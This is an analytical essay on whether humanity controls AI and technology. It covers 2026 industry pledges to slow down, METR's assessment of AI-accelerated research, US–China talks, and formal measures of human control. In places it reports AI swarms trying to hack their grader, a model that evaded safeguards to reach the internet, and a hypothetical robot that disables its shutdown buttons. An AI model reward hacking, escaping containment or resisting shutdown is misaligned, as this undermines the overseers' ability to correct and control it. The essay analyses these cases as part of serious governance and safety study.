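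A reader can accept every historical step without sharing their optimism. The essay *Water Above the Ocean* is by another technological determinist, who worries about AI for that reason and doubts that rulers would stay kind to citizens whose work they no longer needed.

### Edited babies and mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have held back from some things they could do, or might soon be able to do. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The twins could pass the changes on to any children they have. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A survey of national policies published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted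 it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

By the end of 2025 no other team had announced such a birth, but the restraint was under some pressure. American start-ups had begun raising money for research on editing embryos, while three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on using the technique.

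Mirror-image bacteria do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but all known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They thought making one was at least a decade away, and they urged researchers not to attempt it and funders not to pay for it. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror-image cells and stopped. At meetings in 2025, scientists broadly supported this restraint but disagreed about how much of the preliminary research should stop too, because mirror-image molecules on their own could make useful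 drugs.

One objection is that neither technology offered much profit or military advantage. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening their embryos, and a mirror-image bacterium would threaten whoever released it. Dafoe expects competition to leave people little choice when refusing a technology would expose a country to defeat, which isn't true of either of these. States have been worse at keeping promises to give up a technology when they saw a military advantage in it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

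These cases refute the claim that people never hold back a feasible technology, but not the narrower claim about decisive technologies. They also show the value of acting early. When the 38 scientists spoke up, no company had billions of dollars invested in mirror-image bacteria.

With AI, the equivalent moment may have been in 2023, when an open letter asked developers to pause for six months and none did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still argues that a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, people must either slow a technology down before they understand it or wait until they do, by which time powerful companies depend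 on it.

### How fast the public wants AI to develop

In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. About 80% wanted it to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

A poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, had similar results that autumn. According to figures quoted in a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, while 64% thought developers should hold off building superhuman AI at least until it was proved safe. The word "unregulated" probably put some people off. Gallup's question is fairer because it mentions a downside of having rules, and the answers were equally lopsided.

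These polls covered only Americans, and people in other countries may feel differently. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The question wasn't about the pace of AI development, and the Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, but the gap is a reason not to treat American caution as an aim that all of humanity shares.

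In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went further than either poll. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says companies are pressing ahead without broad public consent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right.

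No government has adopted such a ban. Development may be continuing because developers want to slow down but can't agree on how, or can't keep an agreement once they make it. In either case, people lack collective control over AI. Alternatively, developers and the governments that could stop them may have decided that it is better to continue. In that case somebody does have control, though perhaps not the people who answered the polls.

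### An agreement among rivals

In September 2026 the leading developers said publicly that they wanted to slow down. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours all four of the biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government for regulation (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

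Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

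He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

An agreement between companies to slow down AI development could break competition law, which protects customers from cartels and generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei says that the companies will need the government's help. Cowen is reassured that AI systems would find it hard to collude against people, but difficulty in coordinating can also work against people if it stops developers from slowing down together.

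They got little of it at first. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists President Trump's opposition, the profit motive, and competition at home and abroad among the obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would wait until after 2026 while it continued its safety work.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) points out. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution"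 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies had asked for help with slowing down, but the accord mostly dealt with how they would check their own work.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to research how to make future models more capable.

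A 14-day wait is short. If Anthropic finished such a model every 90 days and made no progress while it waited, each round would take 104 days, and progress would slow by about 13%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei himself calls the wait a small first step.

### Has anything slowed down?

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had over the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

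*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up in AI development. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts this finding with Amodei's appeals for a slower pace. The contrast describes the company's year fairly, but it doesn't show that anyone broke a promise, because Amodei published his appeal in mid-September, after about eleven of the months that METR studied. The effect of the autumn's promises will show up only in models that the companies train in 2027.

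The development of advanced AI will also be hard for outsiders to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the reasonable grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. Scientists caught the illegal CFC producers in China by sampling the air, which anybody can do, whereas METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access.

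The public had already received an incomplete picture. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. In the private version, the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

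An outside group examined the company's judgement and publicly disagreed with part of it, and the company soon announced that it had met the threshold. This was a correction of sorts, but the company set the threshold, chose what the public could read, and decides what to do next.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Agreements among American companies can't bind Chinese ones. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, but nobody signed anything (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September the two governments held a dialogue on AI, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

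Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence but didn't reach a specific definition. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

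Reports of this agreement, such as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), are based on Bessent's spoken remarks. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi had spoken more broadly at the September talks of keeping AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In contrast, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting.

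The wording matters because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer has ten seconds to approve a machine-generated list of targets. Ordinary soldiers have sometimes restrained a government by refusing to fire on a crowd, but a government that needs only one officer's approval can look for one who will give it. Bessent also mentioned only "major" military actions, and nobody has said which actions count as major.

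Even a precise version of the agreement would not address most of the danger of gradual disempowerment, because it would not apply to banks, ministries or film studios. The agreement also does not limit how fast either country develops AI. Just before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. It was trying both to agree on safety with China and to stay ahead of it, a combination Amodei also recommends.

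So the two governments have failed to agree on the pace of development. They are like the countries in the treaty example before any have joined, except that it is less certain that both want a treaty.

### Choosing to go ahead

Two companies that are both racing may want different things. In the hypothetical payoffs below, one kind of company would prefer that everyone slow down together, and the other that everyone go ahead. Higher numbers are better for the company.

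| What happens | Company that wants a joint slowdown | Company that wants to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both it and its rival slow down | 3 | 1 |
| Only its rival slows down | 4 | 4 |
| Neither slows down | 2 | 3 |
| Only it slows down | 0 | 0 |

Without an agreement, both kinds of company race, because each does better by racing whatever its rival does. They behave differently only when offered a rule that binds everyone. The company that wants a joint slowdown accepts, since it would get a payoff of 3 instead of 2, while the other refuses, since it would get 1 instead of 3. So we can't tell from the fact that everyone is racing whether people have lost control of AI or are getting what they want. Seeing who asks for a binding rule and who turns one down is more informative.

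Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz quotes them as writing that AI development must preserve "humanity's control over its own future", which implies that humanity has such control now.

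But Amodei doesn't want to stop. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, which would no longer apply if those states verifiably stopped too. He also believes that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely, and he would presumably still believe this if every rival stopped. Those who signed the 2025 statement, by contrast, want a ban until there is scientific agreement and public support. Some of the people with the most influence over AI have therefore considered stopping and decided against it, so the absence of a ban is not something that everybody regrets and nobody can fix.

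They may also disagree about how much control people should ultimately keep. Lotz describes earlier Axios reporting that some Anthropic employees have come to expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Others strongly contest that view. Amodei has disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. If such a handover happened because a few developers thought it wise, competition would not fully explain it.

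Governments have made choices too. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Neither law limits how quickly companies may improve their models. The American administration could propose such a limit to Congress or to China, but it has mostly preferred to keep the country's lead in AI. That may be a mistake, but an elected president made the decision, and voters could have expected it.

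All of this is consistent with the weaker part of Barnett and colleagues' argument, that people can delay a technology but not forgo it. A delay could still be very valuable. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A delay would help less with institutions that adapt slowly. If the gap between policy and public opinion closed by 5% a year, the hypothetical rate used for the American states, two extra years would close only about 10% of it.

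The congressional elections of November 2026 have been American voters' only chance so far to respond to the companies' call for a slowdown. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift and reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI. The new Congress meets in January, the earliest that Anthropic plans to begin training its next model.

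## How a baseline of human control could be specified

To tell whether AI is taking control away from people, one has to specify what control they have now. This baseline could be specified in at least five ways, and the objection that humans were never in control is much stronger against some than others.

| Baseline | What would count as a loss | How to measure it | Whose control it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
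| Humanity acts as one agent | Humanity stops forming and pursuing aims as a unit | Look for a body that can decide and act for everyone | Humanity as a whole |
| People's combined influence | Outcomes no longer move towards what people want when their wants change | Compare outcomes when people want different things | Everyone who has some influence, however unequal |
| The ability to stop or correct a bad course | People can't reverse a mistake before the damage is permanent | Compare the time people need with the time they have | Those who can organize, or remove officials |
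| Institutions' dependence on people | Institutions run just as well without people | Estimate what an institution would lose if people withdrew | People who are hard to replace |
| The chance of fuller control later | People can never come to steer deliberately | Track foresight, cooperation and which decisions are still reversible | People now and in the future |

### Humanity as one agent

Humanity could control its future the way a driver controls a car only if it were an agent. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), defines an agent as anything that has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. *Group Agency* (2011), which List wrote with Philip Pettit, illustrates agency with a simple robot that scans a table and sets fallen bottles upright.

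Companies and states can be agents too. Economists explain what a firm does by supposing that it wants profit, and scholars of the Cold War often model the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that if the best explanation of an organization's behaviour requires it to have goals, this is a provisional reason to accept that it really has them. The pedestrians on a street do not meet this condition, because attributing goals to them as a group does not help explain what they do.

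People can also act together without forming an agent. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. None can rescue the child alone, so they form a human chain. They share an aim and achieve it, but there is no answer to what the group would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company, by contrast, has procedures for pursuing its goals in new situations. Its members go along with these procedures, willingly or not, and some person or process has the authority to speak for the company, so it can make promises and keep them.

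List and Pettit showed that majority voting is not enough to turn a group into an agent. Suppose three countries agree that they should ban a chemical if it is harmful and has a substitute, and otherwise leave it alone.

| | Is it harmful? | Is there a substitute? | Ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Country B | Yes | No | No |
| Country C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

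Each country's votes are consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for a ban while a different majority rejects the ban itself. To act as an agent, the group needs a way to resolve such conflicts, for example by voting only on the reasons and deriving the decision from the results.

Humanity has no such procedure, so the objection succeeds against this baseline. Gradual disempowerment can't stop humanity from being an agent if it never was one. The baseline is also a poor guide to human control. If machines held every post in a government, the state could still have beliefs and goals and act on them, so it would still be an agent by List's definition even though no people were in charge of it.

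### People's combined influence

A group can be able to do things without being an agent. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations* (2023), gives the example of a forest path that thousands of people gradually cleared by walking the same way. They never made a plan, and none of them could have cleared it alone, but the path resulted from what they did rather than from how the plants happened to grow.

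Collins gives three reasons for saying that the group itself has the ability. First, the result depends on how people's actions fit together, which a list of what each could do in isolation would leave out. Second, the group would keep the ability if some members left and others took their place. Third, the group's ability explains the result better than thousands of separate accounts of individuals would. Collins therefore thinks that humanity is probably able to limit global warming, but argues that it has no obligation to do so, because only something that can make decisions can have obligations.

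Voting shows how large the gap between individual and collective influence can be. Suppose 101 voters each choose between two options by tossing a coin. One voter is decisive only if the other 100 split evenly, which has a probability of about 8% (the number of ways to pick 50 people out of 100, divided by 2¹⁰⁰). In the other 92% of cases, that voter's choice doesn't change the result, even though the 101 voters together determine it completely.

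So the fact that almost nobody can change an outcome alone is not evidence that people as a whole can't. Much of the objection's appeal comes from how powerless each person feels, and that feeling, though accurate, is misleading about what people can do collectively.

It also matters whose influence counts, because a society could have a great deal of collective control while many of its members have none. If 60 of the voters in the example always choose one option and the other 41 always choose the alternative, no single voter is ever decisive. The voters as a whole still settle the result, but the 41 lose every time. IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, describes this as Pettit's problem of the "sticky minority".

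### Measuring influence in bits

One way to quantify influence comes from artificial life research. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a goal that would be useful to almost any creature. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more places it can go, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. They wanted to measure what these have in common.

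Counting the actions open to a creature doesn't work, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have many. Klyubin and colleagues instead treat the creature's actions as messages that it sends through the world to its own senses. Its empowerment is the largest amount of information about its actions that can arrive there:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the creature senses afterwards, and I is their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum, which engineers call channel capacity, is over all the ways the creature could choose its actions. A creature that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable results has an empowerment of 3 bits, since 2³ is 8. If nothing it does changes what it senses, its empowerment is 0 bits.

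The same calculation can describe a society. Suppose people collectively choose one of two outcomes. With probability *p* they get the one they chose. Otherwise a coin toss decides, standing in for markets, rivalry between states and everything else that nobody directs. People can also get their choice by luck, so the outcome matches it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or (1 + *p*)/2. The capacity is

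1 − H((1 + *p*)/2)

where H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). This is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain an event of probability *q* is. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty.

| *p* | Chance that people get their choice | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.066 |
| 0.03 | 51.5% | 0.00065 |
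| 0 | 50% | 0 |

Suppose the objection is largely right, and *p* is only 0.3 today. People then have less than 7% of the capacity they would have if they fully determined the outcome. If AI reduced *p* to 0.03, they would lose 99% of that capacity, so people could still lose most of their control even if they have little today.

How much control matters depends on what people are choosing, even if 99% of very little is still very little, as someone who holds the objection might reply. If one of the two outcomes would kill a million people, a *p* of 0.3 lets people cut its probability from 65% to 35%, which saves 300,000 lives on average. With a *p* of 0.03, they would still save 30,000.

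The number of lives saved falls by 90% because it is proportional to *p*, whereas a small capacity falls by about 99% because it is roughly proportional to *p* squared. Both figures are correct, so anyone who claims that people have lost most of their control has to say which measure they are using.

### What capacity leaves out

Capacity doesn't measure whether people like the result. A government that always did the opposite of what voters chose would have a capacity of 1 bit, the same as one that always obeyed, because the vote would fully determine policy in both cases.

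Pettit's account of popular control in *On the People's Terms* (2012) requires more than this. In one of his examples, a man who waves his arms in a busy junction influences the traffic but only causes chaos. A police officer who does the same gives the traffic a pattern, and so controls it. Pettit thinks that people control a state only if each of them has effective influence that does not depend on anybody's goodwill. Together, they must also push the state in a direction acceptable to all of them, or at least to all who are willing to live on equal terms with others.

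Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, shows that influence and direction do not always go together, even in Pettit's own model. In that model, public debate produces norms that everyone accepts, and the government may choose any policy that breaks none of them. Ingham imagines two citizens and three policies, *x*, *y* and *z*. The government likes *z* best, then *x*, then *y*.

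| Norm | Policies it allows | Does citizen 1 accept it? | Does citizen 2 accept it at first? | Does citizen 2 accept it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | *x*, *y*, *z* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fair opportunity | *x*, *y* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Merit | *y* | No | Yes | No |
| Priority to the worst off | *x* | No | No | Yes |

At first both citizens accept fair opportunity, which rules out *z*, so the government chooses *x*. Citizen 2 dislikes *x* because it violates the merit norm. Citizen 2 then comes to believe that *x* is the only acceptable policy, but also stops accepting fair opportunity. Efficiency is now the only norm the two citizens share, so citizen 2's change of mind causes the government to switch from *x* to *z*. Ingham proves that popular control of this kind must sometimes fail in such ways unless a single citizen's norms dictate policy.

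A baseline of combined influence should therefore include whether outcomes move towards what people want when their wants change. Caughey and Warshaw studied this question for policy in the American states.

Using capacity as the measure also depends on there being someone who can choose. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" that can carry out any sequence of actions. Ten countries that could each give up a harmful gas have the same capacity before and after they sign a treaty, because their combined actions determine the amount of gas either way. The treaty lets them choose the result they all prefer, which is most of what matters, but the measure doesn't capture this change.

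Adding up individual scores doesn't solve this problem. Each of the 101 voters alone has a capacity of about 0.0046 bits. These capacities add up to 0.46 bits, less than half of the 1 bit the voters have as a group.

Finally, people may pass on choices that are not really theirs. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues made the first systematic, large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) summarizes the core of their measure as whether an assistant distorts a user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants sometimes wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving the user's values, and that some users appeared to follow the scripts word for word. Among conversations with user feedback, the potential for disempowerment became more common over time,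 though Sharma and colleagues are not sure why.

The study measures effects on individuals, not on society. But if most voters took their opinions from an AI system, they could still decide every election, and a measure based on their votes would show no problem.

### Counting the goals people can reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) define a person's power as, in effect, the number of different possible goals that the person could reach if they chose to. They square the person's chance of achieving each possible goal, add up the results, and take the base-2 logarithm of the total to get the person's power in bits.

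| Situation | Sum of squared chances | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The person picks either of two outcomes and gets it | 1² + 1² = 2 | 1 |
| The person picks one of two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all | 4 × (½)² = 1 | 0 |
| One of two outcomes happens at random, whatever the person does | 2 × (½)² = ½ | −1 |

Squaring the chances favours reliable options over gambles. Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents, but often use 2. The chances also depend on what people know, what they expect others to do and how often they make mistakes, so extra options can reduce a person's power by making it harder to pick the right one.

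If the people who get their choice with probability (1 + *p*)/2 count as one person, their power falls from −0.24 to −0.91 bits when *p* falls from 0.3 to 0.03. That drop is a third of the full scale, which runs from −1 to 1. It is much smaller than the 99% loss of capacity that the same change causes, but it still takes people most of the way to the minimum.

To combine many people's scores, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with the least power. In its simplest form, it divides 1 by each person's sum, adds the results and puts a minus sign in front. Two people who each have two reliable options score −½ − ½, or −1. If one of them loses an option and the other gains 1,022, they score −1 − 1/1,024, which is worse. No gain to the powerful can make up for leaving somebody with only one option. Under a baseline of this kind, it would be a severe loss if a few owners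 kept all their influence and everyone else lost theirs, even if the total number of options had grown.

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase this measure of human power instead of guessing what people want. They tested the idea in a tiny simulated world with a robot and a person, where a locked door blocked the person's way to a goal. The robot wasn't told what the goal was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way.

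They also expect some less welcome behaviour. A robot might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make it harder for them to cooperate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance because it can understand research that they can't. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which uses a similar measure, notes that it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is growing too. The answer depends on whether the baseline measures how much people can do in absolute terms or compared with machines.

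### The ability to stop or correct a bad course

The baseline could be people's ability to stop civilization when it is heading somewhere terrible, which they might have even if they can't steer it. The objection that humanity already lacks control is weaker against this baseline, because people have corrected some large mistakes, as when governments tightened the ozone treaty. The objection is stronger where whoever stops first loses out to competitors.

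This kind of control depends on speed. Suppose a society needs eight years to notice and reverse a bad policy, and the damage becomes permanent after twenty. If AI shortens the twenty years to five, people have lost the ability to correct the mistake, even though their elections, courts and newspapers work as well as before. AI might also help people notice problems sooner, and cut the eight years to two.

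Institutions can test part of this ability before they need it. Hospitals switch off the mains to check that their generators work. A ministry could similarly take an AI system out of service for a week and see whether its staff can still do the job.

The baseline also has to specify who has the power to correct mistakes. A general who can end a bad policy by overthrowing the government has that power, but the public doesn't.

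A philosophical account of control over weapons helps explain what human involvement has to include. Campaigners and diplomats worried about autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control" over them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two conditions for this:

- *Tracking:* the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
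- *Tracing:* it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it, who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

A drone that can't tell an ambulance from a tank fails the tracking condition, even if an officer launched it. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets may not understand the system well enough to meet the tracing condition. But a system can meet both conditions without a person approving each step. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* draws on "guidance control" from the philosophy of free will. On this view, roughly, people can be responsible for their actions if they act from a capacity to respond to reasons, even if they could not have done otherwise.

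Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss civilian machines such as self-driving cars, but their conditions are much harder to apply to an economy. Markets partly meet the tracking condition, because production responds to what buyers want, though buyers with more money have more influence. Markets mostly fail the tracing condition, because nobody is responsible for a market price, such as the price of tin. If the baseline were meaningful control of the whole economy, the objection that people don't have it would be right. But people have more control over particular companies and ministries, where they can often find out who made a decision, and they could lose that control.

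An AI system that aims to give people more power could still resist being stopped. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. The robot would generally disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. If it estimated that its help was very valuable, it might disable the pause button too. The number of goals people can reach and their ability to stop a machine are therefore different baselines, and a system that protects one may weaken the other.

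Jedlička is more optimistic that people would react in time, because they respond to what they believe is coming, not only to what has already happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to displace them may start to resist long before it can. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could divert or reverse gradual disempowerment.

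A bank run shows how quickly people can react, but the reaction doesn't correct a mistake. Customers withdraw their money to protect their savings, and together they destroy the bank. Alarm about AI could similarly produce a lot of conflict without producing the rules most people want. Resistance counts as control only if it moves the outcome toward what most people want.

### Institutions' dependence on people

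A farmer looks after cows because he needs them, but the cows don't control the farm. Being needed likewise gives people some protection even when they control nothing. The objection therefore does not refute this baseline.

In the economy, Kulveit and colleagues measure this need by what people earn and spend. They note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and that people can spend mainly because they do useful work. They distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy, perhaps through dividends or a basic income, but AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the economy stops maintaining the supply chains people rely on.

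Labour's share of income is easy to track, but it can be a poor guide to how much an institution needs its workers. Imagine a port that spends 5% of its revenue on crane drivers and 20% on office staff. If the drivers strike, no ships unload, whereas an office strike leaves the port running at 90% of its normal capacity for a month. The drivers have far more leverage despite their smaller share of revenue.

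A better test of human control than labour's share of income is how much an institution would lose if a group of people withdrew, and how long it would take to replace them. For a government, the loss might be tax revenue or soldiers. If AI could take over the work of crane drivers within a day, for example, the drivers would lose their bargaining power before they lost their wages, so the labour share might not fall until it was too late for them to bargain.

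This baseline counts only people who are hard to replace. Small children and people too ill to work have never been directly protected by others' need for their work. They have relied on relatives, laws and other people's sense of decency, which could still protect people if nobody's work were needed. Slaveholders depended on enslaved people's work, but this did not protect enslaved people, because they could not safely withhold it.

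If institutions stopped needing people, people would lose protection rather than control. The loss could still be disastrous, but a report on it should not describe it as humanity losing control.

### The chance of fuller control later

A five-year-old has little control over their own life, but would lose a great deal if someone made sure they could never gain it. Humanity might be in a similar position. Even if the objection is completely right about the present, AI could take away humanity's chance of gaining control later.

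Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, describe this chance in *The Choice Transition* (2024). They divide history into periods by the forces that best explain each one. For billions of years these forces were physical, such as gravity pulling gas into stars. Then came biological evolution and, with humans, cultural evolution. All these forces were blind, meaning that no foresight guided how one gave rise to the next.

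People are the first exception, because they can plan ahead. So far they do this well only on a small or medium scale, such as putting up a building or running a vaccination campaign. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that today's world, with its nuclear weapons and changing climate, is what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. They largely agree with the objection's account of the present, because they think forces that nobody chose still have the most influence on the world.

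Cotton-Barratt and Douglas see three obstacles to steering on a larger scale: people don't understand the long-term effects of what they do, many care more about the short term, and cooperation is hard. They call these barriers only "of degree", because people have some foresight, some concern for the future and some ability to cooperate.

If somebody overcame all three obstacles and had enough power, deliberate choice could become the main force in history. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call this the choice transition. People would need only to foresee new forces, such as a destructive kind of competition, and decide whether to let them grow. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the change would probably be permanent, because whoever was steering could prevent anything from displacing them.

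AI could help people gain more control over their future by improving forecasts and by negotiating for people who don't have time to talk to everyone. AI inspectors could also check that rival companies or states were keeping an agreement without revealing their secrets, which would make such agreements easier to trust.

It could also leave less room for choice. A company today can survive while spending some of its profit on things its owners and staff care about, partly because its competitors are also inefficient and employ people with consciences. If AI-run competitors had neither limitation, companies that pursued anything except growth might disappear. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suspect that whoever these competitors worked for could still reach an agreement eventually, unless too many of the AI systems had escaped oversight by then.

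This baseline fits a widely used definition of existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Kulveit and colleagues cite Ord when they argue that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if nobody became poorer, because people could no longer direct resources toward goals they chose. That loss does not depend on how well people direct resources now.

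The argument assumes both that people have a real chance of gaining fuller control and that gradual disempowerment would reduce that chance. The second premise is plausible, because people who had lost their income, their influence as voters and their ability to organize would find it hard to take charge later. The first is less certain. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a choice transition is very likely at some point, but they allow that the world may grow more complicated faster than anyone learns to understand it.

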